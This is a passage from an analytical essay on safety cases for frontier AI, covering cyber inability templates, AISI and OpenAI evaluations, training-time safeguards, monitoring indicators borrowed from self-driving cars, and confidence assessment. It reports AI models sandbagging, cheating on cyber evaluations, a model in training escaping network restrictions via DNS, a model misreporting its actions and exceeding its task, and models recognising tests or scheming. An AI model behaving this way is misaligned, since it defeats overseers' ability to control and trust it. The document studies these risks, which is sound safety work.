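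Goemans and colleagues anticipated much of this. An evaluator who met their most demanding standard of elicitation would probably have tried a debugger. Under that standard, evaluators should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the model stops failing for silly reasons and further work gains little. They should also follow public leaderboards to see which enhancements others use, record their own efforts, and give the transcripts to an independent reviewer.

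But the effort they required depended on the attacker. They defined prosaic underelicitation as falling short of what the attacker in question could foreseeably achieve, and said that limited efforts may be enough when the attacker is unsophisticated. This makes sense if attackers have to build their own tools, but the data analyst in the example can download the hobbyist's software in a minute, despite being unable to write it. Where good tools are free, evaluators have to assume that even the weakest attacker has them.

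Their other protection was a cautious pass mark. The developer might treat the model as dangerous once it solves 8 exercises instead of 16, to allow for improvements it does not know about. This would have worked if the model had solved 9 exercises with the short prompt, but it does not help when the model scores zero. A safety margin only helps if poor testing still reveals part of the skill.

The software may also have appeared only after the test. In that case, the evaluators may have met the standard and written a case that was sound at the time. The paper includes a procedure for revising the case but lists it as evidence about novel attacks, whereas this attack is conventional and only the tool is new. Other researchers later looked to self-driving cars for ways to keep the template up to date.

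### The contribution of safety engineering

The upper part of the template would have been familiar to an assurance specialist. Besides the notation, Goemans and colleagues borrowed two standard ways of getting from one claim to the next, from a 2014 paper by Robin Bloomfield and Kateryna Netkachova. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as when cyber risk becomes a list of risk models. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, as when "bad at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "fails these exercises". The writer has to state the assumption behind each step. In these examples, the assumptions are that the list is complete and that the exercises are realistic. Goemans and colleagues also named an earlier set of templates for autonomous vehicles, by Bloomfield and four others, as an influence on the structure.

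The lower part is mostly new. People who test a railway detector try to make it fail because failure is dangerous, whereas in an inability case success is the dangerous result, so evaluators have to help the model as much as they can and hope it still fails. They also face two problems that a detector doesn't pose, since a model may do better when a question is reworded and may deliberately underperform. Goemans and his co-authors turned to METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, for advice on elicitation. For the risk models, they relied mainly on a study of how to protect AI models from theft and on advice from UK AISI. They concluded that the older literature offers only a foundation and may not transfer well to frontier AI.

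The authorship is consistent with this division, since none of the seven authors is among the assurance specialists whose work they used. The paper lists Goemans, Buhl and Schuett at GovAI and the other four at UK AISI. The institute's web page for the paper names Buhl, Korbak and three colleagues but leaves out Goemans and Schuett, so the institute's author lists can be incomplete.

The acknowledgements thank 23 people for feedback and input on the ideas, including Bloomfield, one of the best-known assurance specialists. Some of the others had written about safety cases for frontier AI, but he is the only one whose work on assuring other kinds of system appears in the bibliography. The template therefore ranks one grade above Clymer's 2024 paper and GovAI's paper on the scale of contact, because it acknowledges an assurance specialist as well as reusing the field's form of argument. The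 paper does not record what Bloomfield said or whether his comments led to any changes.

### The cyber tests of 2026

In a 2024 post, UK AISI presented the inability template as a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but not as a permanent solution. It expected confidence to fall as a model's scores approached the threshold, because small doubts about the exercises, the pass mark or sandbagging would matter more. If the threshold is 16, for example, a score of 2 leaves far more room for error than a score of 14.

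Sixteen months later, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described tests of a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The institute sorts its capture-the-flag exercises into difficulty levels, which include the template's technical non-expert, apprentice and practitioner. No model could complete any task at the highest level, expert, before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of them, so a developer could hardly claim that it scores below an apprentice.

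Exercises like these test one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to chain many steps together. The institute had therefore built "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

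The institute found that models got further when they could process more tokens of text, and that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. Like the software in the invented example, the money spent on a test can change its result. A model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one, so an evaluator who stops early has not shown that the model is incapable.

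In May the institute tested a newer version. According to the institute's results, quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. In April, Mythos Preview had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers. The institute had been careful not to read this as weakness at attacking industrial equipment, and the May results justified that caution.

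UK AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The latest models then beat that trend too, though The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that it was unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump. A safety case that relies on a wide margin between score and threshold would not last long at either doubling rate.

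None of this proves that Mythos Preview could bring down a real waterworks. The AI Security Institute pointed out that its simulated networks had no defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute had also told the model to attack and given it network access. It concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems under those conditions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a broader point from sceptics, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its release. That is a reasonable argument against panic, but it does not support the inability argument, which is that the model could not do the harm even if somebody tried.

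The template deals at length with scores that are too low, because these could make a dangerous model look safe, but scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the flag through a flaw in the test has not necessarily shown the skill the test was meant to measure, so some of the 2026 results may be too high.

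### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave up the inability argument for one of its own models that summer. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for managing severe risks, has two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development as well for models at the Critical level. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. An inability argument fails once the developer lacks good grounds for saying that the model is not dangerous, even if nobody has proved that it is.

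The proof came soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, classed Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-defended real systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

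The first evidence was Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test was contaminated, which usually means that the model's training data included the answers, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than the company's previous model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

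These results are much more direct than the ones in the template. The template needed a long chain of assumptions to get from failed exercises to a claim about real infrastructure. An evaluator who watches a model break into a hardened browser needs far fewer, because one success is enough to show that the ability exists. Inability is harder to show, and by 2026 there were fewer cyber tasks that models could not do.

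### Arguments that rest on safeguards

Once a model has the dangerous skill, the developer has to argue that nobody can use it to do harm, or that the harm would stay small. In its 2024 post, UK AISI said it was working on "medium-capability" cases, which would combine inability with safeguards against misuse, and "high-capability" cases, in which the model might itself cheat on tests or attack the safeguards. It expected both kinds to usually still rely on some inability claims. For instance, a filter that blocks hacking questions gives little protection if the model can launch an attack that nobody asked for.

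Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly distinguishes between inability cases and control cases against misuse. It defines a safety case by quoting the British defence standard, and cites both the Ministry of Defence and Irving's 2024 post. This is rare visible evidence of an idea moving from safety engineering through UK AISI to a company, although it is only one sentence and two citations.

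*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), whose first author is again Clymer, builds on the cyber template and other earlier sketches. Its top claim, unlike the template's, is that a model with its safeguards in place does not increase the risk of some large-scale harm above a threshold. The developer can therefore concede that the model alone would be dangerous.

A safeguards case must also specify how long the protection will last. The example gives the developer one month to notice that risk is rising and change the deployment before the risk crosses the threshold. The month, which Clymer and his co-authors called arbitrary, stands for however long a developer conservatively expects to need. Monitoring mattered only for novel attacks in the cyber template, but safeguards need it continuously because a new jailbreak can quickly defeat them even when the model's capabilities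 haven't changed.

OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra has the same general structure. OpenAI accepted that the model was dangerous without protection and argued that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It addressed both misuse by people and harmful actions the model could take without authorisation.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse, used classifiers to detect abuse, and restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. To limit unauthorised action by the model itself, OpenAI relied on training and on monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its work. It tested both models by giving them very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with the surrounding security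 systems left as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might stop legitimate work by mistake, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI released the model two days after *Path to Astra*, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) called significantly strengthened protections.

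Laid out in CAE, this would be an incomplete safety case. It has a top claim and evidence, some of it quite specific, but no argument connecting them. In *Path to Astra* the company did not say what refusal rate would have been too low, how many of the remaining 8.5 per cent of requests the classifiers would catch, or how much weight readers should give the bait test if a model can detect that it is being tested. In 2024, Goemans and his co-authors had also criticised companies for leaving readers to work out why low scores meant that a model was safe.

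### Safety cases for training

OpenAI adopted the term a few weeks later, after another failure. On 20 September a model in training used a badly configured DNS service, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get past network restrictions and reach the internet. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese technology site IT之家. On 28 September, during the stoppage, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally those documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star", but it doubted that cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those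 in aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They apply to reinforcement learning only, and leave out both internal use and public release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. The Astra argument and the cyber template were about release, so this proposal covers an earlier part of a model's life. Several of its recommendations correspond to defeaters that an assurance specialist would look for:

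- A model may behave well only because it recognises a test, so developers should track how often that happens and set a level at which they stop.
- A model may learn to hide its intentions, so the automated graders that give rewards should not see its step-by-step reasoning.
- Someone, or some agent, may alter the records, so developers should store transcripts where nobody can overwrite them.
- An alarm may go unanswered, so training should pause automatically if nobody responds in time.

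According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the company also proposed that several senior people review each safety case, such as a head of research, a head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which gives people who know the system a personal interest in the document. Haddon-Cave would probably have approved, because nobody who flew the Nimrod had helped to write its safety case. But all of the reviewers work for OpenAI. GovAI had warned in its 2024 paper that a company's own staff may not be independent enough. A veto is also less useful as a safeguard when the reviewer's career depends on the next model.

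OpenAI took the concept from safety-critical industries in general. Its introduction to the guidelines cites neither UK AISI nor any assurance specialist, and the only work it links to is another OpenAI post. It also doesn't mention the cyber template or the safeguards example, which had been public for well over a year. This is one-sided reuse, the lowest grade on the scale of contact, and a looser kind than Google DeepMind's, which gave its sources.

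Reactions were cautiously favourable. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not sure the measures would be enough, but thought they would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried them out. He wrote this just after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before going beyond its task. These faults would have mattered little in an inability case, but they matter a great deal once the developer's argument depends on how a capable model behaves.

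By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as one of the new processes the company already had in place. It said that a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Outsiders had started to test some of the underlying claims. In October, Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire under which they would assess its alignment work and safeguards from within. OpenAI said the assessments would complement its safety cases.

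Apollo's assignment is the closest of these to a safety case. Mowshowitz sets out its terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
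- Their reasoning would give it away if they did.

An assurance specialist would call this a decomposition and would ask whether the four claims together are enough. Apollo will publish its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo was one of UK AISI's partners on safety case sketches in 2024. All four assessors come from AI research, and none is an established safety assurance group. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement falls short of the promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

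Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed an industry-wide rule that would require a company to prove its safeguards are adequate each time its models are about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December. UK AISI had described the same change of argument two years earlier, saying that models near a dangerous threshold would need a case based on safeguards. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first level to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. It left open who would enforce the rule and what role governments would have.

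## Keeping a safety case up to date with methods from self-driving cars

The cyber template's procedure for revising a safety case covers only novel attacks, so the hobbyist's free software would not have triggered a revision. A case can also go out of date if the company connects the model to a web browser, users share a better prompt, or the attacker's targets become easier to reach.

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and her co-authors proposed a Dynamic Safety Case Management System that would revise a case over time, with software doing part of the work. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), Lee, Zhu and colleagues describe its two main parts, checkable safety arguments and safety performance indicators (SPIs). Both parts, which engineers had developed for cars, connect the claims in a case to the current state of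 the AI system and to live measurements.

### An engineer picks up the template

Cârlan had worked on car safety at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, where she studied what should happen to a safety case when the car changes. In *Enhancing State-of-the-art Safety Case Patterns to Support Change Impact Analysis*, Cârlan and Gallina (2020) expected connected cars to keep acquiring new kinds of partner systems, which would keep changing the setting assumed in the safety case. In *Checkable Safety Cases*, Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues complained that engineers still did the safety work by hand, which was complex and expensive and held back teams that wanted to release software in short cycles. Her co-authors on that paper came from Continental, Siemens and Mälardalen University in Sweden.

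This makes her an assurance specialist. She applied her field's methods to an argument written by AI researchers, whereas until then it was mostly AI researchers who had borrowed from assurance.

The documented link between Cârlan's paper and UK AISI is the template the paper uses, which AISI staff co-wrote. AISI had invited this kind of use in 2024, when it said it wanted, where possible, to publish sketches that companies, academics and civil society could inspect and build on. It did not name Cârlan or her co-authors among its partners, and its list of safety case publications does not include their paper, so this is one-sided reuse on the scale of contact.

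Another study of the same template, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), involved more contact. It examined how far anyone should trust the template's argument, and Marie Buhl, one of the template's authors, helped plan the project. The researchers worked in Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, a 12-week programme in which experienced professionals do unpaid, part-time research with guidance from outside experts. In summer 2026 those experts included Elizabeth Dearden-Williams of UK AISI and Robin Bloomfield, on separate projects.

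### Checkable arguments

An ordinary safety case is a document, so if an engineer deletes a requirement, the claim that relied on it stays in the text until somebody notices. A checkable case links the claim to the requirement, so software can flag the claim when the requirement is deleted.

*Checkable Safety Cases*, a poster with the same short title as the paper, outlines how this works. Claims that recur across cases get a fixed type with a known meaning. The software links each claim to the engineers' models of the system, such as its requirements and design, and attaches a rule for what counts as consistent. When an engineer changes a model, the software rechecks the rules.

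In the invented railway signal example, test runs with every type of train supported the claim that the detector does not miss trains. A checkable case would link that claim to the operator's list of trains. If the operator adds a lightweight railcar, the check fails because the list now includes a train with no test run. The failure shows that the evidence no longer covers the claim, but the software cannot determine whether the detector will miss the railcar.

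Cârlan and her co-authors explain elsewhere that under two car safety standards, ISO 26262 and UL 4600, engineers first work out what a change affects and then update the safety case. Her research mostly automates the first step. In *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022) applied this automation to a machine learning component that detects pedestrians. When there was a change in the range of things the component might encounter, their method analysed the effect on the datasets and performance requirements and made recommendations to the safety engineers, who still had to decide what to do.

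*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) expresses each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula, so that a search through the argument can highlight any evidence that a change has invalidated. Its example is the camera-based emergency brake on a driverless factory vehicle.

Frontier models are harder to treat this way because there is less design documentation to check them against. A car's engineers have documents specifying what each part should do, but AI developers, as Lee and colleagues point out, discover many of a model's capabilities only after training and cannot always trace its behaviour back to a design. For example, no design document lists "cannot find vulnerabilities" as a property of the model. The links therefore have to point to things the developer does record, such as the model version, the tools the model can use and its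 latest test scores. Even the version can be uncertain when a company builds its product on somebody else's model, since the supplier may change it without notice.

### Safety performance indicators

The second part of the system comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), it takes its definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56, as UK AISI did. UL 4600 also leaves "safe" for the writer of each case to define, much as the cyber template left "unacceptable" undefined.

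A safety performance indicator (SPI) consists of a measurement, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, stress that the claim is false if the measurement crosses the threshold, but may still be false if it does not.

For the railway signal, an indicator might count the trains that the detector registers in one section of track but not in the next. A rising count would disprove the claim that the detector does not miss trains. But if rust hid a train along the entire branch line, the detector would never register it in any section, and the indicator would stay at zero while the signals behind the train showed green.

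UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count things that have already gone wrong, from leading indicators, which are meant to give warning beforehand. For a self-driving car, collisions are a lagging indicator and unexpected fail-safe activations are a leading one. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. It highly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with what the lagging indicators later record, so that engineers can correct the predictions.

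Some of its other provisions would suit AI developers well. Engineers have to record which configuration of the product each measurement came from. For a frontier model, the configuration would be the version, the system prompt and the available tools, since changing any of these can alter how the model behaves. Engineers also have to reconsider their indicators whenever they update the software. The standard highly recommends measuring a company's safety culture, which UK AISI admitted it had left out of its first template.

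After a breach, engineers look for the cause. They can then correct the safety case and its indicators, restrict how people use the system, or change the system itself. For cars, Ratiu and colleagues list restrictions that range from a lower speed or a smaller permitted area to grounding the whole fleet.

The method was still new in the car industry when Cârlan's paper applied it to AI. Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen's driverless vehicle business and its software company CARIAD, wrote in the same year that the limits of SPIs were not well studied. They examined the argument for using SPIs and found 11 ways to challenge it. For example, a safety case may be too large to cover with indicators, or a warning may come too late to prevent an accident.

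### One new tool, traced through the cyber case

The example of the hobbyist's software shows how the two parts would work together on the cyber template. The model solved none of the 40 exercises in the developer's tests, where the cautious pass mark was 8. Suppose the developer also attached three indicators to the case before release. The indicators and their thresholds are invented, like the rest of the example.

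| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The model is worse than an apprentice at finding vulnerabilities | Exercises solved in a weekly test with the best free tools | 8 of 40 |
| The evaluators got as much out of the model as an attacker could | Gap between the evaluators' score and the best published score | 2 exercises |
| The company can withdraw the model in an emergency | Time taken in a monthly shutdown drill | 4 hours |

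Three weeks after release, the hobbyist publishes the software along with a score of 20. The gap between 0 and 20 is far above the threshold for the second indicator. A few days later, the developer runs its weekly test with the new software and also gets 20, which breaches the threshold for the first indicator. The shutdown drill is unaffected.

The system then follows the links upwards. Two claims have lost their support: that the model does not raise a data analyst to an apprentice's level, and, above it, that the model would not help anyone carry out conventional attacks. The system also flags the top claim, that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because it depends on both the claim about conventional attacks and the one about novel attacks. The developer's choice of attacker and exercises is still valid, so nobody has to redo it.

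An engineer now has to find out whether the score reflects the model's actual ability. The model may have cheated, as others had in AISI's tests, in which case it is a false alarm. If the score is accurate, the inability argument has failed, and editing the document will not fix it. The developer can add safeguards and write a different kind of safety case, restrict the model's use in the meantime, or withdraw the model.

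Software cannot make that choice. Senior management could make it after a separate team has reviewed the case, as GovAI suggested, but a company earning money from the model has a strong reason to call the score a fluke. It would help to settle before release who decides, how quickly, and what happens to the model in the meantime.

The words "with the best free tools" in the first row also matter a lot. If the developer had repeated its original test, with a short prompt and a basic command line, the score would have been zero every week, and each zero would have made the original mistake look better supported. Somebody has to keep looking for new tools, which is hard to automate.

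Cârlan and her co-authors demonstrated their system on a cyber template, and Lee and colleagues call it a concept. A template has blanks where a developer's evidence should go. A demonstration on a template can show that the claims are precise enough to link to indicators, but not how many alarms would be false, whether the real ones would come in time, or whether executives would act on them. Answering those questions requires a deployed model and a company willing to record what happened.

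### Harm that is hard to count

Self-driving cars are easier to monitor than frontier models because people notice crashes. Suppose a fleet has eight minor collisions in a typical month. If a software update doubles the rate, the next month's count will probably be near 16, and engineers can investigate before anyone dies.

The worst outcomes in an AI safety case are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence that a model meets GovAI's limit of one catastrophe in ten million years. A model 10,000 times more dangerous than that limit allows would still have a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe.

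Less extreme harm may be common enough to count but hard to detect. If a criminal uses a model to break into a company, the developer may not find out, because the criminal won't report it and the damage happens on someone else's computers. Barrett and colleagues questioned the template's reliance on monitoring for novel attacks, because such attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks even without AI.

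Because counting accidents has limits, UL 4600 also uses leading indicators, an approach that carries over to AI reasonably well. Without waiting for a disaster, developers can track test scores, successful jailbreaks, the time taken to fix them, and near misses in simulations. OpenAI, for instance, could repeat its bait test with every new version of a model.

Car engineers can check whether fail-safe activations become more common before collisions do, and correct the threshold if they don't. AI developers would still find it hard to check whether their indicators predict anything, because they have few known disasters to compare them with. The pass mark of 8 would therefore depend on the same expert judgement and volunteer experiments as it did at release. The developer could use the indicators to check whether the model still meets the pass mark, but not whether the pass mark is right.

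Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. One of their "meta-SPIs" raises an alarm if a loss occurs without a warning from any lower-level indicator, which would mean the set of indicators is inadequate. This would work for AI after investigators had traced an attack to a particular model, but not for attacks that nobody had noticed.

These problems make the initial safety argument more important for an AI model than for a car. A manufacturer can release a vehicle in one district, count the minor incidents and improve the safety case before expanding. A developer worried about a single catastrophic attack may get no minor incidents to learn from, so the case has to be nearly right from the start. Continuous monitoring is still worthwhile, because it would have caught the hobbyist's software, but it does not justify releasing a model on a weak argument.

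### Adoption since 2024

No safety institute or AI company appears to have adopted or tested the system in 2025 or 2026. The closest work in UK AISI's publications is the safeguards example by Clymer and colleagues, which also involves watching a measurement and acting before it crosses a threshold.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends the company for this but asks what would make an update necessary. The paper gives the framework only 23 per cent for monitoring whether its safeguards keep working, and recommends a systematic, continuous scheme. A list of safety performance indicators (SPIs) would specify when an update is needed, since each SPI names a claim and the measurement that would show that the claim is false.

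OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 come closer to UL 4600. They include a stopping level for models that recognise tests and an automatic pause if an alarm goes unanswered. This gives them a measurement, a threshold and a response, as in UL 4600, but they don't link these to a particular claim. The developer could use such a link to see what else in its argument had failed.

Researchers have taken up Cârlan's proposal more readily. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, built on it in their own set of reusable templates. Each template must state which events should prompt the developer to recheck the case. Their worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, which is very different from a frontier model. They also reviewed 112 studies on AI safety cases and structured arguments, and found that at most a tenth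 linked claims to both monitoring after release and decisions about what to do.

An SPI can also reduce confidence in a safety case without disproving a claim. If a score rises from 0 to 7, it is still below the threshold of 8, but a sensible decision-maker would trust the case less. Barrett and colleagues left the question of how such measurements should change confidence in a safety case to further research.

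## Measuring confidence in the template's argument

A developer that completes the cyber template claims that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can be certain of that, so whoever decides on release also needs to know how far to trust the claim. In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried to assess this for part of the template, using Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0. They hoped to express confidence as a probability, which a developer could use to identify the most important doubts and decide when it had done enough work. They found the probability very hard to justify, though trying to estimate it could improve the safety case.

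The study lists only Arcadia Impact's taskforce as an affiliation for its six authors, so it is not evidence of co-authorship between the two professions. They thank Marie Buhl for help with the plan, guidance throughout and detailed comments, and Benjamin Hilton, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for reviewing the work. When Hilton co-wrote the template, he was at UK AISI and Buhl was at GovAI. On the scale of contact, this is an acknowledgement, though a fairly informative one because it specifies what Buhl did. It does not mean that UK AISI commissioned the study or agreed with it.

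### How Assurance 2.0 works

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) accepted that traditional assurance is often slow and expensive, and that people see it as slowing innovation. They proposed making it more rigorous. In many safety cases, the sub-claims only make the claim above them likely. Bloomfield and Rushby called for deductive steps, in which the claim must be true if everything beneath it is true.

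To make a step deductive, the writer usually has to add a side-claim stating the condition under which the step works. In the railway example, a reliable detector and a reliable interlocking rule out a wrong green signal only if nothing else can cause one. Once that condition is written down, a reviewer can challenge it, for instance by pointing to the fault in the lamp unit.

The assessment has a positive, a negative and a residual part. In the positive part, assessors check the logic and weigh the evidence. They ask how strongly they now believe the claim and how much the evidence changed that belief. One measure of the change is log(P(C|E) / P(C)), where P(C) is the probability of the claim before the evidence and P(C|E) the probability after it. If engineers were already 90 per cent sure of the detector and a test makes them 91 per cent sure, the measure is close to zero and the test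 has contributed little. Bloomfield and Rushby leave it to the people who know the system to decide how much weight is enough.

The negative part is the search for defeaters. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the top one. In the residual part, assessors list the remaining doubts and decide whether the risk from each is small enough to accept. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, one that no credible new information would overturn.

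Bloomfield and Rushby set out their own view of how to apply all this to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), which starts from the principles of classical assurance for computer systems. In their paper for UK AISI's conference, they explained that engineers trust a critical component largely because they understand how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom possible for learned behaviour. When nobody can fully assure a component, engineers usually add another that compensates, such as a guard that checks what the first one does while it runs. Bloomfield and Rushby compared fine-tuning a model to make it safe to asking a fox to guard the henhouse. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complained that attention was moving from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when it should go the other way.

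Most of the cyber template is about the model, and they would not begin there. But Barrett and colleagues chose the part about monitoring and emergency shutdown for their calculations, which is closer to a guard.

### Seven judgements and one number

The template answers the threat of novel attacks with a promise to watch for them and withdraw the model if necessary. Barrett and colleagues added invented details to this promise. Their main claim was that the company could detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims supported it:

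- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The company revises its safety case within five days of detection.
- The company takes the model offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

The side-claim was that these activities follow one another without delay. A separate branch of the argument was that seven days was soon enough, because no novel attack had ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection.

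Each sub-claim also had a side-claim about its evidence. For the shutdown, the evidence was a successful drill, and the side-claim was that the drill resembled real conditions. Barrett and colleagues gave each of the seven resulting judgements a made-up probability to show how the method works.

| Sub-claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in its side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
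| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Assurance 2.0 then offered two ways to combine them. The product method multiplies the confidence values. With 0.8 for the side-claim about delays, confidence in the seven-day claim comes to 0.17. The other method adds up the doubts (1 minus each confidence value) and subtracts the total from 1. The seven doubts here total 1.5, and since confidence cannot be negative, the result is zero.

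These inputs were low, so Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from a target of 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim. To reach it by either method, an assessor would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the seven judgements. A complete safety case is much larger, and with 50 judgements at 99.3 per cent each, the product would be about 70 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify 99.3 per cent confidence in a claim such as the one about shutdown, which is a forecast of what executives will do when withdrawing a product would cost them money. They also noticed that both methods give lower scores to more thorough arguments, because every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the total. A writer who states ten assumptions therefore scores worse than one who leaves them out. Assurance 2.0 let assessors adjust the figure upwards to compensate,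 but the size of the adjustment is also a matter of judgement.

Another weakness of the product method is that it treats the claims as independent. The same budget and staff might support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so a company that is bad at one may well be bad at the others. The sum of doubts doesn't assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues thought it did. It is a lower limit that holds however the claims are related.

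### Fifty forecasters from one language model

Barrett and colleagues estimated the probabilities using the Delphi method, in which experts make separate forecasts, see a summary of the group's answers, and forecast again. They had neither the time nor the contacts to recruit human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. They stopped when the standard deviation of the answers was below 10 percentage points, or after the fifth round. In the final figure, they gave more weight to copies whose answers had stayed steady from round to round.

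The researchers tested the procedure on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and since settled. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70 per cent predictions come true about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration is useful but limited, because a forecaster can achieve it with cautious answers that barely separate likely events from unlikely ones. The panel's answers were less extreme than the humans'. The panel also tended to disagree more on the questions it got wrong, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

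Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold up under investigation, and ran the procedure ten times.

| Defeater in the template | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Victims keep serious attacks secret | 69% |
| Aggregated scores miss what the model can really do | 68% |
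| Developers have reasons not to shut down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Developers cannot see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| The model schemes and resists fine-tuning | 19% |

The averages varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points, and Barrett and colleagues counted this consistency as a strength. It makes the estimates reproducible, which matters if a regulator wants to check them. But 50 copies of one model were all trained on the same data, so they can easily make the same mistake. The first seven estimates are also too close together to help much in deciding which doubt is worse.

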